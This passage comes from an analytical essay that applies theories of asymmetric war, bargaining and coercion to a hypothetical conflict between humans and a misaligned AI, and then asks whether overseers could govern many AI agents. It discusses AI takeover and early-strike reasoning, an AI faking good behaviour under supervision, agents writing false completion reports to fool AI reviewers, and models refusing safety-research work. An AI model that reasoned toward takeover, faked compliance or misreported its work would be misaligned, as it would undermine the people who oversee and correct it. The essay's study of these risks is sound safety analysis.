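For the weak side, the indirect approach is guerrilla warfare, in which fighters avoid pitched battles and gradually wear the enemy down. For the strong side it is what he calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war. This covers killing civilians, putting them in concentration camps and bombing targets of no military value. His theory predicts the winner from the combination:

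| | Weak side defends directly, with regular forces | Weak side fights a guerrilla war |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong side attacks directly** | Strong side wins | Weak side wins |
| **Strong side uses barbarism** | Weak side wins | Strong side wins |

When two regular armies fight each other directly, the stronger one should win quickly because nothing offsets its advantage. Guerrillas avoid direct battle and give up ground to gain time. An army hunting them also tends to kill bystanders, which increases support for the guerrillas. Bombing a country's cities while its regular forces hold out is also slow, and it often strengthens the will it is meant to break, as the German bombing of London did in 1940.

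Barbarism can defeat guerrillas because guerrillas need somewhere safe to retreat to and a population that feeds, hides and informs them. In the Murid War (1830–59), Russian columns in the Caucasus kept losing men to Chechen fighters who attacked and disappeared into the beech forests. The Russians eventually cut down so much of the forest that they could bring up heavy artillery and destroy the mountain strongholds, and resistance soon collapsed. Guerrilla warfare therefore depends partly on the enemy's restraint, and it leaves farms, towns and families in the enemy's hands.

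The 2001 results fit the theory. The strong side won 76% of wars in which both sides used the same approach, and the weak side won 63% of wars in which they used opposite approaches. The opposite-approach wars also lasted longer, 4.86 years on average against 2.69. Arreguín-Toft believes this delay defeats the strong side. Its leaders and public expect an easy victory because they are so much stronger, so a long war makes the government look incompetent. It then has to escalate, which costs more, or resort to barbarism, which risks scandal at home and intervention from abroad.

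He attributes the historical trend to imitation. After 1945 the great powers built armies for fast tank warfare against each other in Europe, while rebels in Algeria, Cuba, Malaya and elsewhere copied Mao's long guerrilla campaign in China. As more wars set one approach against the other, the strong side lost more often.

### Vietnam and the Soviet war in Afghanistan

Arreguín-Toft divides the American war in Vietnam into four overlapping contests. In one, the bombing campaign Rolling Thunder (1965–68), the United States tried to hurt North Vietnam enough to make it stop supporting the guerrillas in the South. North Vietnam defended itself directly, with fighter aircraft, radar and missiles. The US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, reported that the destroyed targets had no military value. The raids also made many North Vietnamese more eager to fight.

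In Vietnam, American troops did far better in pitched battles against regular units than against guerrillas. North Vietnam's leaders studied their defeats in these battles and shifted more of their effort to guerrilla warfare. The US Army responded with search-and-destroy missions, which relied on artillery and air strikes that killed many civilians and drove away potential allies among the South Vietnamese. The US Marines placed small units in villages to fight alongside local people. This approach worked and complied with the laws of war, but it was slow.

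In the fourth contest, the guerrillas faced barbarism, although Arreguín-Toft calls it the mildest kind. The Strategic Hamlets programme moved villagers into fortified settlements to cut the guerrillas off from their supporters. Corrupt officials embezzled the supplies, and many of the displaced villagers became active supporters of the guerrillas. The Phoenix programme, which hunted down and killed guerrilla leaders, was much more effective.

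On this account, the United States had beaten North Vietnam militarily by 1969. But North Vietnam cut back its operations, pulled some troops out of the South and waited for American opinion to force a withdrawal, which came in 1973. The turning point at home was the Tet Offensive of 1968, a wave of attacks that failed militarily. Mack notes that it led President Johnson not to run again, and that the government refused the army's request for more troops for the first time. At the war's peak, American forces in Vietnam were less than a quarter of one per cent of the US population.

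Adrien Schu, reviewing the book in the French Ministry of Defence reading note *How the Weak Win Wars. A theory of asymmetric conflict*, thinks this account undermines the theory. If the United States won the last contest and still lost the war, the two sides' will to continue must have decided the outcome. Arreguín-Toft can answer that the guerrilla war caused the delay, and that public opinion would not have mattered without it. This defence is reasonable, but it means his theory explains only why some wars become long. He still needs something like Mack's theory to explain why the strong side then gives up.

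Arreguín-Toft argues, however, that the United States held back because its leaders feared that using more force would bring in China and start a third world war, not because it cared little about Vietnam. If that is right, another great power limited what the United States could do.

The Soviet war in Afghanistan is even harder for the theory to explain. After conventional operations against the mujahideen guerrillas failed, the Soviet army turned to barbarism and did serious damage to many rebel groups. According to the theory, it should then have won, but it left in 1989 without winning. Arreguín-Toft accepts the war as a counterexample, though he does not think it refutes his theory. The case also shows that a government without elections or a free press can tire of a war.

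### Testing the theory

The 63% figure rests on very few wars. Schu reports that the 2005 book has 151 same-approach wars and only 22 opposite-approach ones. The case list at the end of the 2001 article also has 22 opposite-approach wars, and the strong side failed to win 14 of them. If one treats those wars as independent trials, that result is compatible with a true rate between about 43% and 80%. So the weak side clearly did better in opposite-approach wars than in same-approach ones, but the data do not establish that it wins most of them.

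The theory also leaves most of the strong side's failures unexplained. Arreguín-Toft could identify the strategies in 49 of the failures on his list, and in 35 of those both sides had used the same approach. These 35 exceptions to the theory include the most famous defeats of great powers since 1945: Vietnam, the French defeats in Indochina and Algeria, and the Soviet war in Afghanistan. A footnote in the article, however, describes Vietnam as an opposite-approach war.

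The spread of guerrilla warfare also explains little of the trend. Opposite-approach wars rose from 5.9% of the total in 1800–49 to 22.2% in 1950–98. If the strong side's chances in each kind of war had stayed at their long-run averages, this shift would have lowered its share of victories by about 7 percentage points, but the actual fall was 39 points. Schu found that the strong side became less successful even in same-approach wars, winning 93% of them in 1800–49 but only 68% in 1950–2003. Something else must have helped weak sides, and Arreguín-Toft discusses several candidates in the book, including the spread of modern weapons, the rise of nationalism and the superpowers' Cold War habit of arming each other's enemies.

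In *Arreguín-Toft, Ivan. How the Weak Win Wars*, a review of the book, Souva (2007) points out that armies don't choose strategies at random. Geography, technology, the type of government and the character of its leaders all probably affect the choice. A side with mountains to hide in and a loyal population is more likely to fight a guerrilla war, but it would also be harder to conquer whatever strategy it chose. Democracies may be less willing to use barbarism, in which case the type of government could affect the outcome by ruling out some strategies. Souva also regrets that the book does not give separate figures for guerrilla warfare and barbarism, so readers can't tell how often each one failed.

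A list of wars also leaves out the disputes that never became wars. A weak side that expects to lose may give in without fighting, and its surrender then doesn't count as a victory for strength. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia, for example, is missing from the list, although it achieved its aim at once. A reader on the political science blog Duck of Minerva cites work by Stam arguing that this selection hides much of the effect of military capability. But strong states also avoid some wars because they expect to get stuck in them, and those cases are missing too. The win rate therefore shows how superiority performs once two sides have decided to fight, which is probably where it performs worst.

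The definition of "win" also matters. Arreguín-Toft counts stalemates and unfinished wars, including the Korean War, as failures for the strong side. This makes sense if the question is whether the strong side got what it wanted, but a weak side that "won" may only have survived. North Vietnam outlasted the United States despite terrible losses, but it never gained any power over it.

Whether a war counts as a victory can also depend on when it is judged. The publisher's summary of Arreguín-Toft's book says the United States won its war in Afghanistan "in a few months" in 2002. The overall figure of 71.5% appears to include both this war and the 2003 invasion of Iraq as victories. But the Taliban returned to power in Kabul in August 2021. Recoding Afghanistan as a defeat would lower the figure by only half a percentage point, but a reader who looked up this war in 2005 would have drawn the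 wrong lesson from it.

### Insurgencies and the second war in Afghanistan

*Paths to Victory* (2013), a study by the American research institute RAND, examines the question from the government's side. It covers all 71 insurgencies that ended between 1944 and 2010, according to RAND's volume of detailed case studies. These wars differ from those Arreguín-Toft studied because the stronger party was often a local government fighting its own rebels, sometimes with foreign help.

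The lead author, Christopher Paul, summarises the findings in The Strategist's *Paths to victory in the Australian defence and security context* (2013). Governments won 14 of the 28 wars in which foreign troops fought for them, about the same rate as governments without such help. A large foreign ground force did roughly as well as a small mission of advisers, special forces and aircraft. The quality of the government's forces counted for more than their size whenever the difference between the two mattered.

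Three things were present in every government victory and never occurred together in a defeat:

- The government's forces were flexible and adaptable.
- The government and its own troops were clearly committed and motivated.
- The government managed to cut the rebels' supply of money, fighters and equipment.

In RAND's cases, governments still needed superiority in battle to win, but it was not enough. No government won unless its forces could overmatch the rebels and make them fight as guerrillas. This is compatible with Arreguín-Toft's view that guerrilla warfare is the weak side's best choice, because it can be the best option even for a side that is losing. Rebels usually adopt it because they would lose an open battle, and they may return to regular warfare once they can win one.

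RAND's emphasis on supplies also helps explain the Soviet case, since the mujahideen received weapons and money from abroad throughout the war. RAND's research also casts doubt on barbarism as a remedy. An earlier study, *Qualitative Comparative Analysis of 30 Insurgencies, 1978-2008* (Paul, Clarke and Grill 2012), concludes that repression wins phases of a war but usually not the war itself. Arreguín-Toft recommends against barbarism because, although it can bring military victory, it backfires if the aim is lasting political control, as it did for the French in Algeria.

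A government's commitment and adaptability are easier to see after it has won, so scoring a war that is still going on is a fairer test. RAND's *Counterinsurgency Scorecard* does this for Afghanistan, subtracting the number of harmful factors present, out of 11, from the number of helpful ones, out of 15. Experts gave Afghanistan a balance of +2 in early 2013, which put it among the historical winners. RAND added that there was cause for concern and that conditions might change when foreign troops handed security over to the Afghan government. That government collapsed eight years later, as the last American forces were leaving.

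The war in Afghanistan fits Mack's theory well. The United States overthrew the Taliban government within a few months, and nearly twenty years later its troops could still defeat Taliban fighters in open battle. But the Taliban had nowhere else to go, and the United States could leave whenever it wanted.

### Iran and the will to fight

The American and Israeli war with Iran in 2026 has revived the debate. In *Why the Strong Lose and the Weak Become Strong* (Small Wars Journal, April 2026), the anthropologist Scott Atran argues that the attackers expected a rapid political collapse and ended up in a longer and wider conflict. He attributes this to "devoted actors", people whose identity has fused with that of a group and who hold certain values sacred and won't trade them for anything. Threats and bribes have little effect on such people, and violence may only strengthen their commitment.

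Atran's team studied fighters in Iraq, including the Islamic State group (ISIS), Kurdish forces and the Iraqi army. The groups whose members identified most closely with them were the most willing to take casualties and keep fighting. In a 2025 survey in Gaza, about a fifth of respondents qualified as devoted actors. Atran thinks that a minority like this can strengthen a whole population's resolve, and that the Revolutionary Guard, whose senior leaders went through the 1980s war with Iraq, plays a similar role in Iran.

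Atran's work improves on Mack's in one respect, because he tries to measure resolve in people, whereas Mack infers it from the structure of a conflict. But what people tell an interviewer about sacrifice may differ from what they do under fire, and ISIS lost Mosul despite its fighters' devotion. Atran acknowledges that winning the Second World War took overwhelming power. He wrote his essay while the war with Iran was still going on, so it is better evidence that early air strikes failed to bring down a government than of how such a war ends.

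Weak sides have also found cheaper ways to impose costs. An article published by the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences applies Arreguín-Toft's theory to Iran's hold on the Strait of Hormuz and to the Houthi attacks on shipping in the Red Sea. A weak actor can impose costs by making a trade route unreliable, without closing it. Insurers then raise their premiums, shipping companies send vessels the long way round, and the stronger side has to pay for constant patrols. Cheap drones let the weak actor keep this up for a long time. The article suggests that weak sides have continued to win more often since 1998, but it offers examples rather than a new count.

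### Which of these weaknesses an AI would share

An AI system trying to dominate people would have no voters or conscripts, and if it fought with machines, nobody would mourn its losses. War-weariness could still affect it if it relied on human allies, as Karnofsky expects it might, because those allies could tire of the fight or change sides.

The stakes would also differ. Mack's theory assumes that the weak side cannot threaten the strong side's survival, but people could threaten an AI's survival by cutting its power or destroying its chips, at least in the early stages. The AI's position would be closer to that of the African settlers than to that of the United States in Vietnam, and it would have little reason to treat the conflict as one project among many. Having everything at stake does not guarantee victory, however. Rhodesia's white minority, which Mack had expected to be a formidable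 opponent, lost power in 1980.

Divided elites are a more plausible weakness. Portugal's rulers fell out over their wars even though the country had no free parliament. Several AI systems with different goals might likewise disagree about whether a long campaign was worth continuing, and some might make a separate peace with people. A single system, or a set of copies that kept the same goals, would not have this problem. We can't tell from the historical evidence whether division or unity is more likely, because no state has ever had an army of identical copies.

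A system that predicts events much better than people do should be less prone to overconfidence. But it would have no experience of this kind of war, and much of what decides the outcome, such as how a population will react to an attack, is hard to learn without trying it. The Americans in Vietnam also lacked more than good information. McNamara came to believe that bombing could not work against North Vietnam, but the campaign continued until late 1968, while his government was divided and the air force blamed the choice of targets. An AI with no rival departments and no public to disappoint could probably abandon a failing plan much sooner.

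The US Army in Vietnam had trained and equipped itself for a land war in Europe, and Arreguín-Toft stresses that forces, equipment and training are hard to convert to another purpose. An AI could pass a new skill to all its copies at once, but it could not change its equipment so quickly. Factories, vehicles and robots designed for civilian work would be as poorly suited to hunting people in forests as tanks were, and its opponents could use the time it took to replace them.

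Humans in conflict with an AI might also lack some of the advantages that weaker sides have had in past wars. North Vietnam and the mujahideen had foreign suppliers, and fear of China limited what the United States did in Vietnam. Humanity as a whole would have no such outside help unless other AI systems took its side. People would presumably be as devoted to their families and countries as ever, but that devotion helps them resist by making them more trouble to rule than it is worth, which would not deter an AI that only wanted them out of its way.

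Human overseers of AI agents have nearly all the weaknesses that Mack describes. A company that runs a million agents also has products to ship and investors to satisfy, so oversight competes for money and staff, just as a limited war does. If the agents seem harmless most of the time, spending more on watching them will be hard to justify.

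## The case that the stronger side gains more by bargaining

Even the winner of a war suffers losses, so a side that could conquer might still do better by making a deal. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett uses this point to argue that a violent AI takeover is unlikely. A powerful AI with its own goals could try to seize everything by force, or it could work, trade and invest under existing laws and become very rich. Wars destroy things and can go wrong, and an AI strong enough to defeat humanity easily would have little to fear from leaving it alone.

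Barnett also doubts that any single AI would get the opportunity to take over. Wealth, national power and company revenue are all unequally spread, but one holder rarely has more than 80% of any of them. He expects AI systems to become better at coordinating only gradually, which would give people time to notice and respond. He puts the chance of a catastrophic takeover in the next 50 years at perhaps 10%, and thinks it may be much higher in the very long run. He expects people to become weak compared with AI systems, but probably to keep substantial legal rights and perhaps much of their wealth.

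Critics reply that a war on Earth would matter little to an AI that could go on to use most of the sun's energy, even if the war set it back 50 years. People would also remain a threat for as long as they could build another AI with different goals. Barnett's argument therefore depends on how much the AI would lose in a war compared with what it could win, and on whether people have anything it would rather preserve than take.

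### A ruler that lives off its subjects

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that even a hostile ruler usually has something to preserve. He assumes an AI that cares nothing for human welfare, wants resources and is far stronger than people. In his example, the AI wants to make as many paperclips as possible and needs zinc, which people own. It buys the zinc as long as governments can punish theft without unacceptable losses. He then supposes that no human punishment works and considers three things that could still restrain the AI.

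Competition between AIs can give each one a reason to take less than it could. Suppose several equally strong AIs each control an area, and people can move some of their production from one area to another. An AI that takes everything drives people away and collects much less afterwards, so it may settle for a smaller share. This protection disappears if the AIs collude or people can't leave. Feudal lords had a similar problem with peasants who moved away, and many responded by tying the peasants to the land.

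Thompson's argument for the case where one AI rules everyone relies on what the economist Mancur Olson called an encompassing interest. A secure ruler in effect owns a share of everything its subjects will ever produce, so it loses income if it ruins them.

Suppose people produce 100 tonnes of zinc a year. The AI can take all of it in the first year, but people then have little reason to work, so they produce only 20 tonnes a year after that, which it also takes. Or it can take 40 tonnes every year and leave enough for production to continue. The better choice depends on the AI's patience, meaning how much it values a tonne next year compared with a tonne now.

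| Value now of a tonne next year | Total value of plunder | Total value of the tax |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 120 | 80 |
| 0.75 | 160 | 160 |
| 0.90 | 280 | 400 |
| 0.99 | 2,080 | 4,000 |

In general, the ruler prefers the tax if δ(S − s) ≥ S − T, where δ is the ruler's patience, S is the plunder taken in the first year, s is the plunder taken in each later year, and T is the yearly tax. With the figures above, the tax is better whenever δ is more than 0.75.

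Thompson expects a superintelligence to be very patient, because a system with backups has no natural lifespan. He therefore warns against designing AI to care only about the short term. Some safety researchers favour that design because such a system would have less reason to seek power or resist being switched off. But an AI with a long potential life may still be impatient. If it expects its developers to retrain it next month, or a rival to overtake it, it has good reason to take what it can now.

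The third restraint is trade on credit, which could protect people even from an AI that has only one chance to take from them. Thompson adapts the idea from Peter Leeson's work on banditry in precolonial west central Africa. If people produce only enough to live on, a thief gets almost nothing. An AI that wants more has to pay in advance for goods that don't exist yet. It will pay if the trade, discounted for the wait, is worth at least as much as ignoring people and looking elsewhere. For example, if the trade is worth 50 on delivery and looking elsewhere is worth 30, the AI will pay as long as waiting reduces the trade's value by no more than 40%.

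If the AI took any surplus people produced, each person would have a reason to stop producing one, even without an organised strike. But in the model, the AI can only steal, pay or walk away. It cannot threaten to hurt people who refuse to work, as slave owners did. An AI that could make such threats would not need to pay in advance.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is impatient. But he accepts that even in his better outcomes, an AI with an encompassing interest might enslave people and provide food, healthcare and education only as far as these increased what it could extract. In the one-ruler case, the AI already dominates people completely, so that part of his argument shows only that a ruler may have reasons not to destroy the people it dominates, not that domination is difficult.

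### Whether people would be worth their upkeep

Each of these restraints works only if the AI wants what people produce. Thompson defends this assumption with the principle of comparative advantage. Even if an AI were better than people at making zinc, it might gain more by designing spacecraft and leaving the zinc to them.

Comparative advantage shows that two parties can gain from trade if both will be there anyway, but it doesn't guarantee that a worker's output is worth the food, land and energy the worker uses. When tractors arrived, horses could still pull a plough, but most farmers stopped keeping them because the feed cost more than the work was worth.

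Suppose the AI in the zinc example takes the first year's 100 tonnes, removes the people and replaces them with machines. If it values a tonne next year at 0.9 of a tonne now, it gains more than it would from the tax once the machines yield about 33 tonnes a year after all costs. If the machines yield more than the 40 tonnes a year it would get from the tax, the AI prefers them however patient it is. Progress in robotics would therefore gradually weaken the protection that an encompassing interest gives people.

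Thompson considers an AI that needs nothing from people. It would have little reason to rob them, but it might harm them as a side effect, for instance through pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to do less damage, if such a deal were easy enough to define and enforce. This is the weakest part of his case, because such an AI would have little reason to accept payment.

### Why a deal should exist

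The political scientist James Fearon's 1995 version of the bargaining theory of war starts from the fact that war destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over. If they could agree on how the war would probably go, they could divide things accordingly, share what the fighting would have destroyed, and both be better off. The argument doesn't require the strong side to want anyone's labour.

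Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies this theory to AI. Suppose two sides, A and B, dispute resources worth 1. A would win a war with probability p, and the winner would get everything except a fraction d that the war destroys. War is then worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B. Both sides prefer a deal to war if it gives A more than p(1 − d) but less than 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d).

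| A's chance of winning | Share destroyed by war | A's share in deals both prefer to war |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% to 60% |
| 95% | 20% | 76% to 96% |
| 95% | 1% | 94.05% to 95.05% |

The gap between the lowest and highest acceptable shares always equals d, so a deal exists even when one side is much stronger, but the weaker side may get very little. If superiority also means that the stronger side loses little by fighting, it gains almost nothing by avoiding war. For this reason, Goldstein limits his argument to AI of roughly human-level power, and says that bargaining models do not apply to people who step on ant-hills. The theory is therefore little reassurance about the enormous lead that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind.

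Goldstein sees human-level AI as a wide middle range, but a commenter on the introduction he posted online, also called *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, disputes this. If AI passes through that range quickly, people might have little time to reach a deal. Another reader objects that negotiating with an AI may be as impossible as negotiating with a hurricane. That seems too strong for a system that plans ahead and predicts people's actions, but such a system might still have no reason to negotiate.

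### Disagreement about who would win

Wars still happen partly because each side has private information about its own strength and determination. If both are optimistic about winning, their demands can add up to more than the pot. In the model, when war would destroy 20% of the pot, a deal is still possible if the two sides' estimates of A's chances of winning differ by up to 25 percentage points. When war would destroy only 1%, a difference of just over one point is enough to rule out a deal.

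Goldstein expects people and AI to disagree widely about their chances of winning a war against each other. No one can convert a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of winning a war, and there is no earlier war of this kind to learn from. Developers can't fully explain how their systems make decisions, and the systems may behave differently in new situations. He also expects people to be overconfident, because many will still see AI as a docile tool.

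The two sides couldn't simply tell each other the truth, because both would have a reason to bluff. An AI that relied on covert capabilities couldn't prove its strength without revealing them.

### Promises that a growing power cannot keep

Even if both sides know each other's strength, they may not be able to trust each other to keep a deal. This is a serious problem when one side is getting stronger, because that side can demand new terms later.

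Suppose an AI would have a 10% chance of winning a war against people this year and a 90% chance next year. A pot worth 1 is available each year, and the winner of a war this year gets both pots, less the 20% of each that the war destroys. If people fight now, they can expect 0.72 a year, or 1.44 in total. If they make peace, they can get at most the whole pot this year. Next year the AI could expect 0.72 from a war, so it would leave them at most 0.28. Peace would give them no more than 1.28 in total, so they would do better to attack now, even if the AI offered them all of this year's pot.

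Israel's attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 followed this logic. Goldstein thinks sudden shifts in power are the most dangerous, because rational rivals may be able to keep adjusting a deal if power shifts slowly. He worries that AI could gain abilities abruptly or speed up its own development.

A misaligned AI with a temporary lead might instead expect people to catch up soon, perhaps by building better-aligned systems to help them. It would then have a reason to strike early. Barnett thinks this argument for a sudden takeover is much stronger than most of the others.

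Some deals would themselves change the balance of power. An AI would become weaker if it accepted an off-switch and stronger if people let it improve itself. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on either, because even a limited right to self-improvement would shift some power to the AI.

He also worries that a war with an AI could escalate. People often limit wars by observing lines that both sides recognise, such as a river, a ban on nuclear weapons or the difference between soldiers and civilians. Such limits usually depend on each side having something similar to lose. An AI may have no cities or civilians, and its data centres may be in human cities, so attacking the data centres could kill many people.

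Goldstein proposes measuring AI capabilities better and limiting how fast they grow. He would also let AI systems own property and make contracts, so that they would have more to lose from war, and he suggests giving them their own territory, perhaps Antarctica. Barnett also favours legal rights for AI.

But people might not be able to keep these promises either. If AI systems came to own 95% of the world's capital within a few years but had no vote, governments would be strongly tempted to tax it away. Giving AI systems the vote would protect their property, but people could not easily take back that political power.

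### Why threats from the very strong can fail

A stronger side may try to get what it wants through threats rather than trade or war. In *Goliath's Curse*, Sechser (2010) argues that great strength can make such threats less effective. A weak state that gives in shows that it can be coerced, and may face more demands as a result. To discourage them, it may fight a war it expects to lose. The strong state could overcome this resistance by asking for less or offering something in return, but its strength makes it more likely to underestimate how much it needs to offer.

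In autumn 1939 Stalin demanded territory, islands and a naval base from Finland to protect Leningrad against a German attack. Finland refused, and the Soviet Union invaded on 30 November. Sechser writes in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* that the Finns sued for peace after more than three months of fighting and gave up more land than Stalin had originally demanded, but that the war killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers. In *Putin is discovering that overwhelming military power can be a curse*, Sechser (2022) adds that Stalin wanted a puppet government in Finland but never got one. Sechser compares this war with Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, which also came after threats had failed. The Finns also suffered heavily by resisting, so the case does not show that a weak side gains by refusing.

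Strong states also take bigger risks. In Sechser's model, the strong side does not know whether its opponent is tough or weak, where war would cost a tough opponent less than a weak one. Both types would accept a modest demand, but only the weak type would accept a large one. Suppose war would cost the strong side 10% of the disputed item's value, a tough opponent 5% and a weak one 10%. The strong side then makes the large demand only if the chance of a tough opponent is below 25%. Now suppose the strong side becomes stronger, so that war would cost it 2%, a tough opponent 10% and a weak one 20%. It then makes the large demand whenever the chance of a tough opponent is below about 45%.

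When the stronger side demands more, more of its threats fail, although it gains more on average. A high failure rate can therefore reflect larger demands as much as weakness. An AI that was very good at judging people's resolve would make fewer failed threats, but people would still have to decide whether to believe its promises.

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro focus on this problem of trust in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*. Greater power makes a state's threats more believable, but it also makes people doubt its promise to spare those who obey. They think a weak state often resists because it expects further demands whatever it does, rather than to earn a reputation for toughness.

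In a 2018 survey experiment, 1,028 Americans considered an imaginary dispute in which China demands that the United States recognise its claim to islands administered by Japan. The scenario varied in which country was stronger in the region and whether China had kept an earlier agreement with Vietnam. When China was stronger, respondents found its threats more credible and its assurances less so, but they found its assurances more credible if it had kept the earlier agreement. They were more willing to accept China's demand if they believed both its threats and its assurances. Answers about an imaginary crisis are only modest evidence of what a government would do, but Libya is a real example of the danger of conceding to a stronger state. It gave up its nuclear programme after Muammar Gaddafi sought assurances that the United States would not try to remove him, and in 2011 the United States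 intervened militarily against his government.

A newly dominant AI would have no record of restraint towards people who couldn't stop it, and it could have faked its good behaviour under supervision. It could let people keep an off-switch as a guarantee, but then it would give up much of its superiority.

Whether an AI could coerce people would also depend on what it demanded. *Coercion, Survival, and War* argues that coercion fails when conceding a demand would endanger the weaker state's survival. If an AI ordered people to hand over their weapons and the computers they could use to build a rival AI, they might well think that complying would endanger their own survival.

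### Treaties before dispossession

A period of bargaining can end, as it did between American Indian nations and white settlers. Truth on the Market's *Raid or Trade?* summarises a 1994 article on their dealings by the economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney. They found that treaties were frequent and battles rare until about 1830, after which warfare became the usual way to settle disputes.

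As The American Conservative describes their explanation, people choose between raiding and trading by comparing the costs. Early settlers who wanted land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on local militias. According to Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, the United States established a standing army during its war with Mexico in the 1840s, and battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades. The army made fighting cheaper for settlers, but rapid growth in their population could also explain part of the shift toward battles.

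Superior force also affected the treaties. *The elasticity of force* (Wood, 1992) concludes that the US government used its military strength to lower the prices it paid for Indian land. This fits the bargaining model, in which the weaker side's share shrinks as its chances in a war get worse. *Settler Colonialism Coercion and Activism* (2020) argues that colonisers used coercion before land exchanges to undermine consent, so even a signed treaty may not show that both sides agreed freely.

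An encompassing interest gave Indian nations little protection, because most settlers wanted their land and had no use for them as subjects. The Spanish in Mexico and Peru relied heavily on native labour, so they had a reason to keep their subjects working, but forced labour in the mines still killed many of them.

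## Two views on whether capable overseers can govern many weaker agents

A ruler that wants its subjects to keep working, as the Spanish did in Mexico and Peru, has to govern them as well as defeat them. The oversight assumption is that a capable enough overseer can do this reliably, even over a very large number of subjects. Its defenders can point to a small administration that ruled hundreds of millions of people, and to a disease that public health workers eradicated. Sceptics can point to peasants, escaped slaves and insects that much stronger authorities never fully controlled.

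### British India

Around 1900 the Indian Civil Service, the elite corps that ran British India, had about 1,000 members, nearly all of them British. The 1901 census counted about 294 million people in India, so there was roughly one member of the service for every 290,000 people. A district officer was both chief tax collector and chief magistrate, often for nearly a million people.

The officials depended on Indian clerks, policemen and village headmen at every level below them to do most of the daily work. In Bengal, under a settlement of 1793, landlords collected rent from the peasants and owed the government a fixed tax. The government only had to check whether each landlord had paid the tax, and it could auction the estate of one who had not. It did not need to watch the peasants or know what they paid. More than 550 princes ruled two-fifths of the territory, with about a fifth of the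 population, under British supervision. The army had about 75,000 British soldiers and twice as many Indian ones.

This is the best historical case for the oversight assumption. A small group with better organisation and weapons governed a population it could never have watched directly, and in Bengal it did so for nearly two centuries. It did this by supervising a much smaller number of intermediaries, judging them by results that were easy to check, and giving them a share of the proceeds. A company could organise AI agents in a similar way, with a few trusted agents each answering for many others.

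But the overseer then depends on its intermediaries. In 1857 most of the Indian regiments of the Bengal Army rebelled, and the British needed more than a year to regain control, with help from other Indian troops and from princes who stayed loyal. Afterwards, rather than rely on loyalty alone from soldiers they had trained and paid, the British raised the proportion of British soldiers and kept most of the artillery in British hands.

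The government also asked for fairly little. It wanted taxes, order and no rival armies, and left much of daily life alone. It had less success when it tried to change family customs. A 1929 law banned the marriage of girls under 14, but many families rushed to hold weddings before it took effect, and officials seldom enforced it afterwards.

Gandhi argued in 1909 that the British held India only because Indians kept them there, and he later led mass campaigns to withdraw that cooperation. By 1946, when thousands of sailors in the Royal Indian Navy mutinied, the viceroy doubted that he could rely on the army and civil service for much longer. Britain left in 1947, partly because it was losing this cooperation and partly because the Second World War had exhausted it. Rule through intermediaries can fail quickly if many of them stop obeying at the same time.

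### The eradication of smallpox

In 1967, when the World Health Organization stepped up its campaign against smallpox, the disease was infecting an estimated 10 to 15 million people a year. The last person to catch it naturally fell ill in Somalia in October 1977. Nobody has caught it since, except in a laboratory accident in Birmingham the following year.

The smallpox campaign at first aimed to vaccinate at least 80% of people in the affected countries. In late 1966 William Foege, an American doctor working in eastern Nigeria, did not have enough vaccine to do this. His team looked for cases instead and vaccinated the people around each one. Transmission in the region stopped within months, before the team had vaccinated even half the population. Other countries then adopted the method. In India, more than 100,000 health workers went from house to house in search of cases, and the programme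 paid rewards to people who reported them.

Several features of smallpox made this possible:

- **The virus lived only in people.** It had no animal host from which it could return.
- **Infection was easy to see.** Nearly everyone who caught the disease developed a distinctive rash, and people seldom passed it on before they were visibly ill.
- **It spread slowly.** Symptoms took about two weeks to appear, and a vaccination within a few days of exposure could still prevent the disease.
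- **The vaccine was cheap and lasting.** One dose protected a person for years, and the freeze-dried version survived tropical heat.
- **The virus did not adapt.** The same vaccine worked from the beginning of the campaign to the end.
- **Most people wanted the campaign to succeed.** Some resisted vaccination, but few had any reason to protect the virus.

Polio shows how much visibility matters. Only about one infection in 200 causes paralysis, so the virus can spread widely before anyone notices. The campaign to eradicate polio began in 1988 and is still unfinished, despite good vaccines and far more time.

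Smallpox eradication also didn't require the virus to do anything. Deleting every copy of a known faulty program from computers an overseer can search is a similar task. Keeping useful agents working within their limits is harder, because the overseer has to stop misconduct without losing the agents' work. An agent that learns can also change its behaviour in response to checks, which the smallpox virus could not do.

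### Everyday evasion

The political scientist James C. Scott lived in a Malaysian rice-growing village of about 70 households from 1978 to 1980. In *Weapons of the Weak* (1985), he describes how poor villagers responded when richer farmers stopped hiring them for the harvest and used combine harvesters instead. They worked slowly, stole small amounts of rice, pretended not to understand and spread malicious gossip about the rich, but they did not revolt. Villagers also paid much less of the official Islamic tithe on grain than they owed.

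Scott argues that such behaviour is the normal form of resistance among people too weak to rebel openly. It needs no leader or organisation, so the authorities have nobody to arrest. Each act is too small to be worth punishing, but thousands of them can ruin a policy. Officials also have a reason to keep quiet about evasion, because publicity would reveal how unpopular their policy was and how little authority they had. The official record therefore tends to make control look more complete than it is.

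The combine harvesters stayed, however, and the poor villagers Scott studied lost much of their income. The landowners could not get full obedience, but they got the change that mattered most to them. This outcome would be tolerable for an AI overseer if the worst an agent could do was waste some computing time. It would be far worse if a single disobedient act could cause a disaster.

It is unclear whether AI agents have anything like the villagers' grievances, but they can still do poor work and report it as good. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that AI reviewers give a reasonable picture of other AIs' work in fairly simple cases, but that agents sometimes write reports that convince a reviewer they have finished something when they have not. Occasionally this happens even when the reviewer has been told to look for that exact kind of cheating. The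 reviewer is another AI model with no obvious lead in ability, so these failures do not show that a much stronger reviewer would do as badly.

Evidence of deliberate sabotage is weaker. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They found no confirmed cases, but two of the models, both from Anthropic, often refused to do the work. An open refusal is a failure of compliance, but it is much easier to deal with than the quiet noncompliance Scott describes because the overseer knows about it at once.

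### Escaped slaves and their treaties

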